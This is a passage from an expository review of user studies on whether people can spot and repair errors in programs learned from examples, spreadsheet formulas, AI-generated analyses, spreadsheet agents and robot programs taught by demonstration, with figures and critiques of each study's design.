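Highlighting still relies on the user to look at the highlighted cells. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) tested a more direct approach, in which the tool prompts the user about cases where the candidate programs give different results, and compared it with letting users browse the programs themselves.

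The 29 participants had to extract data from three messy text files (a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment) by highlighting a few examples in the text. Each person used a different interface for each file, and the order varied. The basic interface only let them highlight examples and see the results. The second also displayed the learned program in English, with a list of alternatives for each of its parts. The third added questions.

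To produce a question, the software took the top-ranked program, replaced parts of it with alternatives, and ran the variants on the user's file. It stopped at the first place where the outputs differed and asked the user which was right. When someone extracted authors from a bibliography, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. The software then added the answer as a new example and searched again. No field needed more than five rounds.

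Mayer and colleagues measured errors at 31 places in the files that they had chosen beforehand because they needed care.

| | Browsing programs | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compared with the basic interface | Fewer (p = 0.06) | Fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Participants who used the feature | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average rating for usefulness, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in the result | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.07) |
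| Trust in running the program on other data | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect. Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions in errors as significant, but only the one for questions meets the usual standard of 0.05. The experiment found no significant difference in errors between the two features, so it doesn't prove that questions work better than browsing. Neither feature made people measurably slower.

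When the computer showed participants an ambiguous place in the file and asked which output they wanted, they could usually choose the right one. This is the best evidence here that people accept wrong programs because they don't see the rows that go wrong. If their main problem had been not knowing what they wanted, showing them the place wouldn't have helped much.

The questions didn't measurably increase participants' trust in using the program on other data, and there is no reason they should have. Every question came from the file the participant was working on, so a program like the one that counted slashes could have passed them all.

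The participants were also unusual. Only one had no programming experience, and more than 50 other people quit the study before finishing the last task. However, participants with more programming experience did not make significantly fewer errors (correlation −0.09).

### Code that nobody reads

Fewer than half of the participants used the program viewer, even though almost all of them could program and the viewer opened automatically. Nine of the 13 who used it didn't report using the list of alternatives. Mayer and colleagues think people may have expected finding the program's error to take longer than adding another example. This is direct evidence that people often don't read code when they can look at results instead.

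Errors may still have fallen when the viewer was available, but that doesn't show that reading the program helped. Mayer and colleagues suggest that participants caught more mistakes because they spent more time looking at the screen. That explanation is uncertain, since they didn't take significantly longer.

A single session could leave up to 10³⁰ programs that fit the examples, so the viewer let people replace parts of one program instead of choosing from a list. The programs weren't easy to read either. One correct program for extracting a list of authors took "everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". CamelCase normally means words joined with capitals in the middle, but this system also counted the surname "Wang". Mayer and colleagues concede that even a programmer wouldn't easily come up with this rule. A careful reader might well reject it even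 though it worked.

Le and colleagues found that reading a program didn't give users enough confidence in it, even if they knew how to code. The first of their two reasons is that the code is hard to understand. Microsoft had released FlashExtract, a related tool for extracting data from text files, and one certified expert in the company's products wrote of a program FlashExtract had learned, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

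The second reason is that users aren't sure what they want the program to do in cases they haven't seen. Clearer code wouldn't solve this, because someone who hasn't thought about middle names may approve even a readable rule like "take the second word". Users who think about unusual names still have to decide what to do with them. "Last word" turns Ludwig van Beethoven into "L. Beethoven", while "everything after the first space" gives "L. van Beethoven" but also "G. Brewster Hopper". Neither program works for a user who wants to keep "van" and drop "Brewster".

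Le and colleagues base this claim on their experience with users and on the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, not on a separate test. Still, it weakens the optimists' argument that people can fix any fault they can read. To fix a rule, a reader must not only understand it but also have a clear idea of how it should treat situations they have never met.

### Inventing new cases

If all the available rows come out right, the computer needs a new test case. One option is to generate an input for which two candidate programs give different outputs, which researchers call a *distinguishing input*. For Zorn's list, the computer could generate an address with six slashes but no "pictures" directory and prompt the user for the number of visits to count. The right answer is 0, which would rule out the slash-counting program.

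Gulwani considered this approach but rejected it because it would make spreadsheet users answer questions about differences that never arise in their data. But those are the differences that matter most in a program that will run on new data. The 2026 method for learning temporal rules from labeled runs, described earlier, also uses distinguishing queries.

*Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that learns text patterns from examples, such as phone numbers that may start with a plus sign. Besides giving examples, the user can mark the plus sign as literal and the digits after it as standing for any digits. These marks immediately remove some of the ambiguity, because an example alone doesn't show which characters matter. The user can also look at further examples, including similar ones and corner cases, and mark parts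 of a learned program as wanted or unwanted.

The extra examples could help with faults that don't appear in the user's own data. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead addresses users' inability to see how the computer searches for a program. Understanding the search might help users choose a better next example, but they would still have to judge whether the final program does what they want.

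Invented cases are harder to use with agents than with text. Anyone can say whether a string is a phone number, but an operator asked what a heating system should do when the outside sensor fails on a cold night may need to think for some time, and could get it wrong.

### Why distrust doesn't lead to better checking

Lau was mainly concerned that people didn't want to use these tools, although accepting wrong programs might suggest that users trust them too much. Looking back on three systems built with colleagues, Lau blames poor usability more than inaccurate predictions.

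SMARTedit learned repetitive text edits. If the user made one mistake in an example, SMARTedit could no longer find a program that fit, so it stopped making predictions and the user had to start again. Its instructions were also hard to understand, such as "set the CharWeight to 1" for making text bold.

Sheepdog learned how to configure Windows laptops by recording experts as they did it. Its model was a black box, so users could find out what a procedure would do only by running it, and could correct it only by recording another demonstration and retraining the model. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might erase the client's hard disk. Lau notes that 99% accuracy isn't good enough for users if the remaining 1% can destroy something.

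CoScripter, the third system, was supposed to avoid these problems. It wrote each script as a list of steps in near-ordinary English, which users could read and edit. Lau chose this format so that people could trust the script not to do anything unexpected. Yet CoScripter's users failed to notice when a script had gone wrong. The text of the script didn't show that the computer had misinterpreted one of its steps.

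Lau also found that users compared the time a tool saved with the time it took to set up and supervise. They thought SMARTedit wasn't worth starting for a quick edit, and some CoScripter users spent longer looking for the right script than the task would have taken. Careful checking takes even more time, so if a tool is only safe when people check every result, they may skip the checks or stop using the tool.

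Later studies also found that people can work faster with PBE and still doubt it. Lee had 16 amateur programmers solve small problems either by giving examples or by choosing the operations themselves. On the six problems that needed several steps, giving examples took about half the time or less. But one participant preferred to choose the operations for larger data sets because "PBE may generate incorrect solutions". Piskac and colleagues gave 27 IT professionals three scripting tasks. The professionals finished faster with an example-based tool than with PowerShell, an ordinary scripting language, but considered PowerShell more helpful.

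General distrust can make someone avoid a tool, but it doesn't help them choose which of 1,000 rows to check. Doubts about a particular result may be slightly more useful. In the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, people who were less sure that their results were correct tended to have made more errors, but the correlation (−0.25, p = 0.07) would be too weak for a supervisor to rely on when deciding which results to recheck.

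Domain experts might do better because they know which unusual cases to expect. Someone who has kept a company's staff list for ten years will probably think of middle names, "Sr." and "van" without prompting. But Mayer and colleagues gave everyone the same three files, and Lee used abstract exercises with numbers and words, so neither study shows how much domain knowledge helps people catch a wrong program.

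## How well do spreadsheet users find errors in work they did not write?

Spreadsheets provide the longest record of domain experts reading and editing small programs. Every formula is a program. For example, =SUM(B2:B9) adds up eight cells, and longer formulas can contain if-then rules like those in a heating controller. For decades, people with no training in programming have written formulas, inherited them from colleagues and changed them. Clicking on a cell usually shows its formula.

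*FxD* (Drosos, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) calls users' ability to find errors in their own or other people's spreadsheets "alarmingly low", citing experiments by Galletta and colleagues (1993) and by Panko and Sprague. The paper also summarizes earlier studies in which over 90% of the working spreadsheets that auditors examined contained errors. Even a low error rate per formula can produce that figure. If 4% of formulas are wrong, independently of each other, a sheet with 60 formulas has a 91% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96⁶⁰).

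These errors can matter a great deal. Microsoft gives the example of a 2010 Harvard economic analysis that informed austerity measures in Greece. Its spreadsheet turned out to contain several errors.

### How many faults do people find unaided?

In *Spreadsheet Debugging* (2021), Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues gave 59 people recruited online a real spreadsheet from the former energy company Enron. The spreadsheet estimated a project's costs using 50 formulas, nine of them faulty. One fault was in the original file, where a formula left out some cells it should have included, and the researchers added the other eight. Participants read a short description of the spreadsheet and marked every formula they thought was wrong, but didn't have to repair any.

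On average, the twenty participants who worked without help found 5.6 of the nine faults (62%) and marked 2.4 of the 41 correct formulas as faulty (about 6%).

The 11 people in this group who had used Excel for more than a year found 6.1 faults on average, compared with about 5.0 for the nine with less experience, a figure inferred from the published averages. But the experienced users also raised slightly more false alarms (2.6, compared with about 2.2).

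Almost a fifth of the formulas in this spreadsheet were faulty, while Mukhtar and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of 3–5% for ordinary spreadsheets. If 4% of formulas were wrong and readers did equally well, about 70% of the formulas they marked would actually be correct. People might mark fewer formulas in a cleaner spreadsheet, but they might also check less carefully. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for faults, whereas people using a spreadsheet at work usually aren't thinking about them.

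### What do people miss when a tool highlights some of the faults?

Software can help by pointing out suspicious formulas. Mukhtar and colleagues' tool, SmellChecker, calculates more than 60 measures for each formula, such as how many cells it refers to, and uses them to predict whether it is faulty. For the experiment, the researchers set the tool up to highlight four of the nine faults and no correct formulas.

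Twenty people used this tool. Another 19 used it with two warnings. Before starting, they had to tick a box acknowledging that the tool detects only certain types of fault, and they saw a reminder when they clicked to finish.

| Average per person | No tool | Tool | Tool with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 9 | 5.60 | 4.05 | 6.26 |
| Sound formulas wrongly marked | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
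| Minutes spent | 11.28 | 6.39 | 10.85 |

People who had the tool without the warnings found significantly fewer faults than people who had no tool. Nearly all of them marked the four highlighted formulas and stopped. The 20 participants marked other formulas only nine times in total, so they found at most 9% of the faults that the tool had missed. The group without a tool must have found at least 32% of those faults, because even if everyone in it had found all four faults that the tool highlighted, they would have needed another 1.6 per person to reach the group's average.

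They also tended to agree that the tool had helped them locate all the faulty cells, although on average they had missed more than half. They found the task easier than the other groups did. Mukhtar and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Panko, who found that people who build spreadsheets are often overconfident about them.

The warnings solved the problem of stopping too early, and 57% of the people who saw the final reminder went back to the spreadsheet. A sentence in the manual wasn't enough, since both tool groups had received one. But the warned group raised the most false alarms and didn't find significantly more faults than people working without the tool.

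Most of those extra false alarms seem to have come from beginners. Warned participants with more than a year of Excel experience found an average of 7.1 faults and raised 2.5 false alarms. The figures imply that the six people with less experience averaged about 4.5 of each. The group is very small, but the result suggests that telling beginners to be suspicious can make them mark more formulas without helping them choose the right ones.

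The experiment was deliberately difficult for the tool, which would probably miss fewer faults in ordinary use. Still, an operator could make the same mistake with any partial check of a learned program. For example, if software confirms that a heating program never sets the target temperature too low in a cold room, the operator might assume that the rest of the program is fine too.

### Does it help to see how a formula works?

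A tool can show people how a formula reaches its result and let them judge it themselves, instead of pointing to suspicious formulas. Drosos and colleagues built FxD to do this in Excel. It lists the steps of a calculation, updates them as the user edits the formula, and uses color to match each expression with its value.

Suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery but delivers orders of $100 or more for free. Someone has written =IF(B2\*C2>100, 0, 5), where B2 is the number of items and C2 is the price of each. For four items at $25, the steps would be:

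1. IF(4\*25>100, 0, 5)
2. IF(100>100, 0, 5)
3. IF(FALSE, 0, 5)
4. 5

The second step shows the fault, because the formula tests for "more than 100" when it should test for "at least 100". But every step would look right unless the order came to exactly $100, so the user still needs to choose a case that reveals the fault.

Twelve experienced Excel users, including four who had never programmed, tried FxD. Each had seven minutes per formula to find the cause of a fault, working on three formulas in FxD and three in ordinary Excel. They found the cause in 21 of 36 attempts with each tool. They were no faster with FxD and repaired only one more formula with it.

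Even so, all twelve said they would be likely or very likely to use FxD. They felt that FxD showed about the right amount of information and Excel slightly too little. They also reported feeling efficient and capable more often with FxD, but those differences weren't significant. Participants were new to FxD, and several thought they would have done better with practice. Some found the list of steps overwhelming for long formulas.

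A success rate of 58% is low given that participants knew every formula was faulty. They didn't have to notice that something was wrong, and they couldn't mistake a correct formula for a faulty one.

### Turning generated code back into plain steps

Spreadsheet users increasingly have to check formulas that no person wrote. *GridBook* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues) introduced the first system that let people type formulas in ordinary language into a cell. When the result is wrong, the user needs to know how the computer interpreted the request.

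Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tried to show users this without making them read code. They call their method *grounded abstraction matching*:

1. The user types a request, such as "calculate average mission length".
2. A language model writes a Python program, which runs on the table. The user sees the result but not the program.
3. Separate software analyzes the program and restates it as a list of short steps in near-ordinary English.
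4. The user can edit the steps and send them back as a new request.

The software in step 3 follows fixed rules, so it describes what the program does rather than what the language model was supposed to make it do.

In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with each person's total hours in space and a list of their missions. The program should divide the hours by the number of missions. Instead, one step reads "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions". STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the program counts only Shuttle missions. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle get an empty cell, which is easy to notice.

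Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over one Shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight. His average should be 1,653.5 hours per flight, but the program gives 3,307. That number looks plausible, so someone checking the results might miss the error, while someone reading the step that counts missions could see it. The journalist can fix it by changing that step to count the commas in the list of missions and add one.

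This is less direct than editing code, because the edited steps go back to the language model as a request for a new program. When Liu and colleagues sent the steps back unchanged, the new program gave the same output about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, someone who edited one step might also have changed something else without meaning to.

Twenty-four people tried either the method or an alternative that advised them on how to break down their requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the two groups needed similar numbers of attempts. But when a program solved only part of a task, people who saw the restated steps were better at recognizing this and building on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group.

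The steps also helped people find faults. One task asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and a participant saw immediately that the program was using the host city instead of the winner. Several participants said the steps helped them check their work and expected them to be even more useful in large tables, where nobody can check every row.

The experiment didn't test that expectation, because its tables had only 20 to 30 rows. It also didn't measure how often people accepted a wrong program. It used Codex, a language model that is no longer available, and most participants had at least some programming experience.

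### Breaking a calculation into columns

A plain description of a program can be accurate and still not reveal a fault. Suppose someone asks for a column of initials, and the program takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names. That description sounds right, but the program returns an empty cell for anyone without a middle name.

*ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) added two features to the descriptions to help users find such cases. The first splits a calculation into *helper columns*, which spreadsheet users often make by hand when a formula becomes complicated. For the initials, one helper column shows the first and middle initials together and another shows the last initial. The user can split the first helper column again and see that the missing middle initial makes the whole result disappear.

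The second feature groups rows that behave alike and shows one example from each group. The software labels every value involved in the calculation as, for instance, empty, an error, true or positive, and groups rows whose labels all match. In a table of 11 names, the nine people with middle names form one group and the two without form another, so the user sees the fault without scrolling through the table.

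Grouping could therefore help people who would otherwise check only the first few rows, but this depends on whether the labels separate right results from wrong ones. If a program takes the second word of each name as the surname, its right and wrong results are both ordinary text, so they could end up in the same group, and the user might see only a correct one.

In the ColDeco experiment, 24 people each judged four generated programs. Two were correct, and two had a fault that affected a few rows. Participants had helper columns for half of the tasks and could always see the descriptions and row groups.

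Participants did well on the correct programs and worse on the faulty ones. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute this to the seven-minute limit and the greater complexity of the faulty programs. They tentatively conclude that people could diagnose such programs correctly without the time pressure. But participants who tended to approve every program would also do well on the correct ones and badly on the faulty ones. Because the correct programs were also simpler, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

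Helper columns didn't significantly improve people's judgments. One faulty program chose TV shows by their popularity, ratings and number of votes. Six of twelve people with helper columns misdiagnosed the fault, compared with three of twelve without them. This difference could easily be due to chance, but people with helper columns were also significantly less confident in their answers. The fault was in the last branch of a chain of if-else rules, and they had to split the calculation four times to reach it.

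Programmatic policies often consist of such chains, so an operator could open every condition and still lose track of which one mattered. Participants nevertheless rated helper columns highly, and one called them a "show-your-work button". Fewer participants liked the row groups at first, but ratings of the groups improved with practice.

### Marketing professionals who couldn't see the code

Most participants in the studies of generated code could program. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) instead tested people in marketing, sales and business development with no professional programming or data science experience. They knew the subject of the analyses they judged, which makes them closer to the domain experts who might supervise an AI system.

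In the first survey, ten people each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. The language model Llama-3.1-70B had written and run the code. Participants saw an explanation of each analysis's methods and results but not the code. The researchers checked the explanations and corrected any that did not accurately describe what the code did.

Participants had good reason to look for mistakes. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of which could be hard to notice. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Everyone had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it.

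Even so, they caught no flaw consistently. They missed some flaws altogether, including ones that could have led to bad business decisions. Some of the mistakes required little or no technical knowledge:

| Request | Problem with the analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | The AI tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored the time of year | A minority |
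| Choose marketing levels that maximize sales | It considered only levels the company had used before | Nobody |
| Add factors that help predict sales | It left out some important ones | Nobody |

Participants were better at spotting mistakes in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. People reading a program are likely to have the same trouble noticing a missing rule, because there is no text to check.

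The participants could critique some technical material. Of the 79 flaws Virk and Liu counted, 72% involved technical content. But the participants often commented on the general approach without examining the details, and some of their criticisms were wrong. For example, one manager wanted to use more data for testing the model than for training it.

Some explanations also contained little that people could use. One included a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales) of about 133,936,095. Its square root is about 11,600, so predictions were typically off by roughly that amount. A marketing manager could compare 11,600 with normal weekly sales but could do little with the original number. Several participants wanted graphs or concrete predictions instead.

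### Do clearer steps and alternatives help?

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 new participants to test two possible improvements. They divided each explanation into labeled steps, in case people had missed decisions buried in paragraphs. For half of the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step, in case people had trouble imagining what else the AI could have done.

Seeing the steps made a substantial difference for only one flaw, the price test that tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it when they saw the steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed it when they saw alternatives along with the steps. With so few people, a difference as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten would occur by chance about one time in seven. The second survey also used new AI-generated answers as well as a new layout.

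The alternatives were often too technical to help. For a sales prediction, one was to replace a "random forest" with "gradient boosting", two ways of combining decision trees. People who don't know either method can't use that suggestion to judge the AI's choice. Two participants complained that the alternatives focused too much on methods.

People who saw alternatives found more flaws on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, and people who saw only the steps found more on tasks 2, 4 and 8. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives sometimes encouraged deeper thinking and sometimes overwhelmed people. There may be a simpler explanation, because each participant alternated between the two formats. If they switched after every task, the same nine people saw alternatives on all the odd-numbered tasks and only the steps on all the even-numbered ones. Those nine might just have been better at finding flaws, which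 would produce the same pattern even if the format made no difference.

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and newer models would probably avoid some of these mistakes. But people wouldn't necessarily be better at catching the mistakes that remain, and they may have less reason to look if mistakes are rarer. The surveys had small samples, and because every analysis contained a flaw, they didn't measure how often people would reject a sound one. They do show that hiding the code and explaining it in English doesn't let domain experts check it reliably, even when they are suspicious and have a financial reason to try.

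### Checking an agent that builds the whole spreadsheet

By 2026, AI agents could build entire workbooks, but they still made many errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on 101 finance tasks, and the best passed only 16%. The agents' numerical accuracy was below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder. They often wrote deeply nested formulas that are hard to audit.

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) draws on a collection of costly spreadsheet mistakes to argue that AI could make checking harder. Someone who writes a formula usually understands what it is for, even if they get it wrong, but when an agent writes it, there may be nobody who does. The paper does not measure this effect, but its argument also applies to learned policies, which no person wrote.

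One response is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 spreadsheet users. The agent asked questions about the task, then presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the plan directly or ask for changes in a chat.

Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke positively about being able to. But participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Participants in Mayer and colleagues' experiment were also far more likely to answer questions than to use the program viewer. Questions seem to get people's attention better than an invitation to inspect or edit something.

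The final spreadsheets were similar with and without a plan. However, the tasks depended on personal preference, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, so the experiment didn't measure whether plans help people catch errors.

Users can also check each step as the agent carries it out. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called PISTA that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains the step, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user correct it before continuing. In a study with 16 people, they found that participants caught errors they would have missed when reviewing a finished spreadsheet.

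This is encouraging, because a mistake is easier to see before later calculations build on it. But someone has to watch, which reduces the benefit of automation. Watching also suits a spreadsheet, which an agent builds once, better than a heating controller, which makes decisions day and night.

Some improvements to a display do not make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People given a detailed record of the agent's actions missed small errors that had important effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

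People who find an error aren't always willing to correct it. Before building PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues watched eight people use a simpler version that let them edit any step. All eight found this useful, but five hesitated to make changes because they couldn't predict how they would affect later steps. The finished version therefore keeps the original sequence when an edit changes later calculations, so users can compare the two results and switch back.

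## Can people who teach robots by demonstration repair what the robot got wrong?

A robot's mistakes are often easier to notice than a spreadsheet's, because people can see a robot let go of a plate in the wrong place, while a wrong total looks like any other number. People who teach robots by demonstration usually get the task to work in front of them, but their programs often fail once someone moves the objects. They don't always use the editing tools that could have prevented these failures.

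### How a demonstration becomes a program

To teach a robot arm, people usually take hold of it and guide it through the task. The system in Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations*, doesn't record the whole movement. Instead, the user says "save pose" at the moments that matter, and each saved step contains three things:

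- the position and angle of the robot's hand
- whether the hand is open or closed
- a *landmark*, the object from which the robot measures the hand's position

Landmarks let the program work when objects move. Before the demonstration, the robot records where everything on the table is. It then uses the nearest object as the landmark for each pose. If no object is close enough, it uses its own base, so the pose stays at a fixed spot in front of the robot. To repeat the task, the robot looks at the table again, matches the objects to the earlier ones by size, and calculates each pose:

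new hand position = landmark's new position + offset

The offset is the distance and direction from the landmark to the hand in the demonstration.

Other systems infer the landmarks from several demonstrations. If the hand always ends up 10 cm from the tray while its distance from everything else varies, the tray is probably the right landmark. Alexandrova and colleagues used a single demonstration because people dislike repeating a task and often don't vary it enough. Their users instead correct the system's wrong guesses on a screen.

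Several demonstrations can also produce a program with branches, for example when a soccer player passes the ball in one demonstration and shoots in another. Programs in the 2014 system had no branches or loops, so a program for stacking three cups worked only with three cups. Alexandrova, Tatlock and Cakmak later designed RoboFlow, a visual language in which users build the branches and loops themselves.

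### A cup, a tray and a jug

Suppose someone teaches a robot to set a cup down on a tray. The tray spans 35 to 65 cm along the table, so its center is at 50 cm. A jug stands just beyond it, at 68 cm. The person guides the robot's hand to 60 cm and opens it. The hand is closer to the jug (8 cm) than to the center of the tray (10 cm), so the robot saves the pose as "8 cm to the left of the jug".

The program replays perfectly as long as the jug stays in place. When someone moves the jug 30 cm to the right, the robot lets go of the cup at 90 cm, well past the edge of the tray.

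| Landmark for the last pose | Nothing has moved | Jug moves 30 cm right | Tray moves 20 cm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jug | 60 cm, on the tray | 90 cm, misses | 60 cm, misses |
| Tray | 60 cm, on the tray | 60 cm, on the tray | 40 cm, on the tray |
| Robot's base | 60 cm, on the tray | 60 cm, on the tray | 60 cm, misses |

The repair is to change the landmark from the jug to the tray. But if someone chose the robot's base instead, the cup would still land on the tray when they tested the program with the jug in its new place. They would discover the mistake only when the tray moved.

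All three programs behave identically in the original scene, just as several rules for extracting surnames give the same result for "Ada Lovelace". But the robot's program has the advantage that its editor draws an arrow from each pose to its landmark, so a user who looks at the last pose can see that its arrow points to the jug. If they realize what the arrow implies, they can fix the program before anything moves.

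### Ten people and a plate

Alexandrova and colleagues tested the system with ten people aged 19 to 26 from a university campus, but didn't report their programming experience. Each person programmed a two-armed robot to do three tasks: put a sponge in a fixed spot, pick up a plate while holding it steady with the other hand, and drop three blocks into a box. They could keep working on each task until they were satisfied.

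All ten participants got all three tasks to work, in an average of 31 minutes. The researchers then ran every program with the objects in five new arrangements.

| Task | Participants' average successes, out of 5 | Expert's successes, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 4.0 | 4 |
| Plate | 2.8 | 5 |
| Blocks | 3.9 | 4 |

The participants' programs succeeded in 107 of 150 tests (71%), and nobody's three programs passed all 15.

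The most common cause of failure was a wrong landmark. Two participants wanted the robot to put the plate down in a fixed spot, but the robot had measured that spot from the plate's starting position. When the plate started somewhere else, the robot put it down in the wrong place. Each of these programs passed only one of its five tests.

The participants could have fixed this by choosing another landmark from a menu. Alexandrova and colleagues think they didn't know about the fault, because they had tried the program in only one arrangement. This fits the tendency Ajaykumar and colleagues describe among novice programmers to put speed and ease ahead of robustness. But nobody had told the participants that their programs would have to work in other arrangements. The study therefore shows what people check without prompting, and the participants might have repaired more if they had seen the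 failures.

Participants often used the picture of the program and sometimes deleted unwanted poses, but used the other editing features less. Most started over at least once. Alexandrova and colleagues suggest that the picture mainly helped people give better demonstrations. For example, someone who wanted a pose at a fixed spot could see that they had to keep the robot's hand away from other objects. This benefit of a readable program doesn't show that people can repair one.

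Editing the program can't prevent every failure. When one of the researchers programmed 12 tasks and tested each in five arrangements, all ten failures happened because the robot had misjudged an object's position.

### Conditions that a demonstration can't reveal

A robot may also need information about when an action is allowed. In *iRoPro* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2021), the user demonstrates basic actions, such as moving a cube from A to B, and planning software combines them to reach whatever goal the user sets. The software needs each action's *preconditions*, which must hold beforehand, and its *effects*, the changes the action makes.

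The robot infers both by comparing the table before and after the demonstration:

- preconditions = facts that were true before but not after
- effects = facts that became true, along with those that stopped being true

If the cube moves from A to B, the preconditions are "the cube is on A" and "B is clear". The effects include "the cube is on B" and "A is clear".

This method misses any condition that stays true throughout a move. Whether one object can be stacked on another doesn't change during a move, so the comparison doesn't detect it. In one of the study's tasks, users had to stop the robot from stacking a cube on a roof-shaped block, and the main solution was to add this condition by hand.

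The study had 21 participants. Six had studied computer science, seven had taken a programming course, and eight had used only office software. Twenty completed all eight tasks, and the one who didn't was from the programming-course group. The six main tasks took 41 minutes on average. People without programming experience averaged 43.6 minutes, about the same as the computer scientists' 43.8.

This is good evidence that non-programmers can edit a robot's rules when they know what the robot should do and can see whether it has found a plan. But they needed some guidance at first. Six of the 20 tried to include intermediate steps in the goal instead of leaving them to the planner. Fourteen wanted to demonstrate a new action when they only needed to change which kinds of object the existing action applied to. In an earlier trial with a partly simulated system, five of 11 people expected the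 robot to notice that a position was occupied, although none of its conditions covered this.

About half of the participants in the main study started with the inferred conditions, and the others had to enter every condition themselves. Those who received inferred conditions tended to leave them unchanged. Those who entered their own took longer to create an action but spent less time on later tasks that involved changing its conditions. Overall, the two groups took almost the same time (41.0 and 41.4 minutes).

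So the automatically inferred conditions saved no time, and they may have discouraged people from thinking about what was missing. But the comparison is weak because Liang and colleagues didn't assign the first five participants at random. They added the second group after noticing that most of those five hadn't changed the inferred conditions.

### When the software fills in missing steps

Some tools make even more decisions for the user. *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied Tabula, which combines a spoken command with a path that the user draws on a map. If someone says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a line to the garage and then to the kitchen, Tabula adds a step for picking up the groceries and chooses a kitchen cabinet to put them in. If the path returns to an earlier point, Tabula adds a loop to the program.

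The 21 participants were aged 18 to 72, averaging 25, and 12 had programmed before. After 26 minutes of tutorial videos, they wrote programs for three household tasks and one task of their own. They never saw a robot run their programs, and Stegner and colleagues don't report how many were correct.

Participants relied on the displayed list of steps to check what Tabula had produced. Six wanted to redo their program after examining the steps, and one said they knew exactly why the program was wrong. But participants couldn't edit a finished recording, so they had to delete it, then speak and draw again. Four asked for a way to edit instead.

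Participants had mixed opinions of the steps and objects that Tabula added. Eleven liked its assumptions because they saved work or seemed like common sense. Thirteen disliked some of the assumptions because they wanted more control, and four people were in both groups. One participant pointed out that assuming a cabinet makes sense for groceries, but a robot moving gravel around a yard probably wouldn't have a container to put it in.

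Only one of the seven participants who knew no programming language welcomed the assumptions. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result casts doubt on the idea that beginners always want the computer to do more.

Four participants thought it was their job to make the house match the program, for example by making sure a container was where it had to be for the program to work. This could work for a cabinet, but the person would need to know every assumption the program depended on.

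### Soccer players who corrected a program by talking

A recording of someone's movements doesn't show why they made them. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), Ajaykumar and Huang asked 11 people to talk while guiding a robot arm. The participants mentioned conditions, such as waiting until an object lined up with a hole, and pointed out their own bad grips. Without the comments, a computer might learn the bad grip as part of the task. But the study was preliminary and didn't use the comments to correct a program.

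Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, let people use speech for both teaching and correction. Twenty competitive soccer players with no programming background taught tactics to a virtual player:

1. The participant wears a headset that shows virtual players on a real lawn, and demonstrates a tactic twice while explaining it.
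2. A language model that can also process images turns the two demonstrations into one program. For example, if the participant passes when a defender approaches and shoots when the defender stays back, the program has a branch for each case.
3. The participant sees a flowchart of the program and watches the virtual player carry it out with a spoken explanation.
4. The participant says what is wrong and can mark part of the chart or a place on the field. The language model then edits the code, which the participant never sees.

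Participants could give at most one correction after seeing the flowchart and one after watching the virtual player. Most gave only one in total.

Kim and colleagues measured correctness by having participants score the virtual player against a list of requirements. They measured completeness by having participants draw their own flowchart, then calculating how much of it appeared in the program's flowchart.

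| | Average before correction | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 70% | +6.9 (p = 0.10) |
| Completeness | 77% | +16.7 (p = 0.03) |

Only completeness improved significantly, and that result comes from just 12 participants. The improvement may also be overstated, because participants drew their own charts after seeing the program's, which could have influenced them. The changes varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 points for correctness and 37 for completeness. Correctness scores were more spread out after the corrections than before, so some programs probably got worse.

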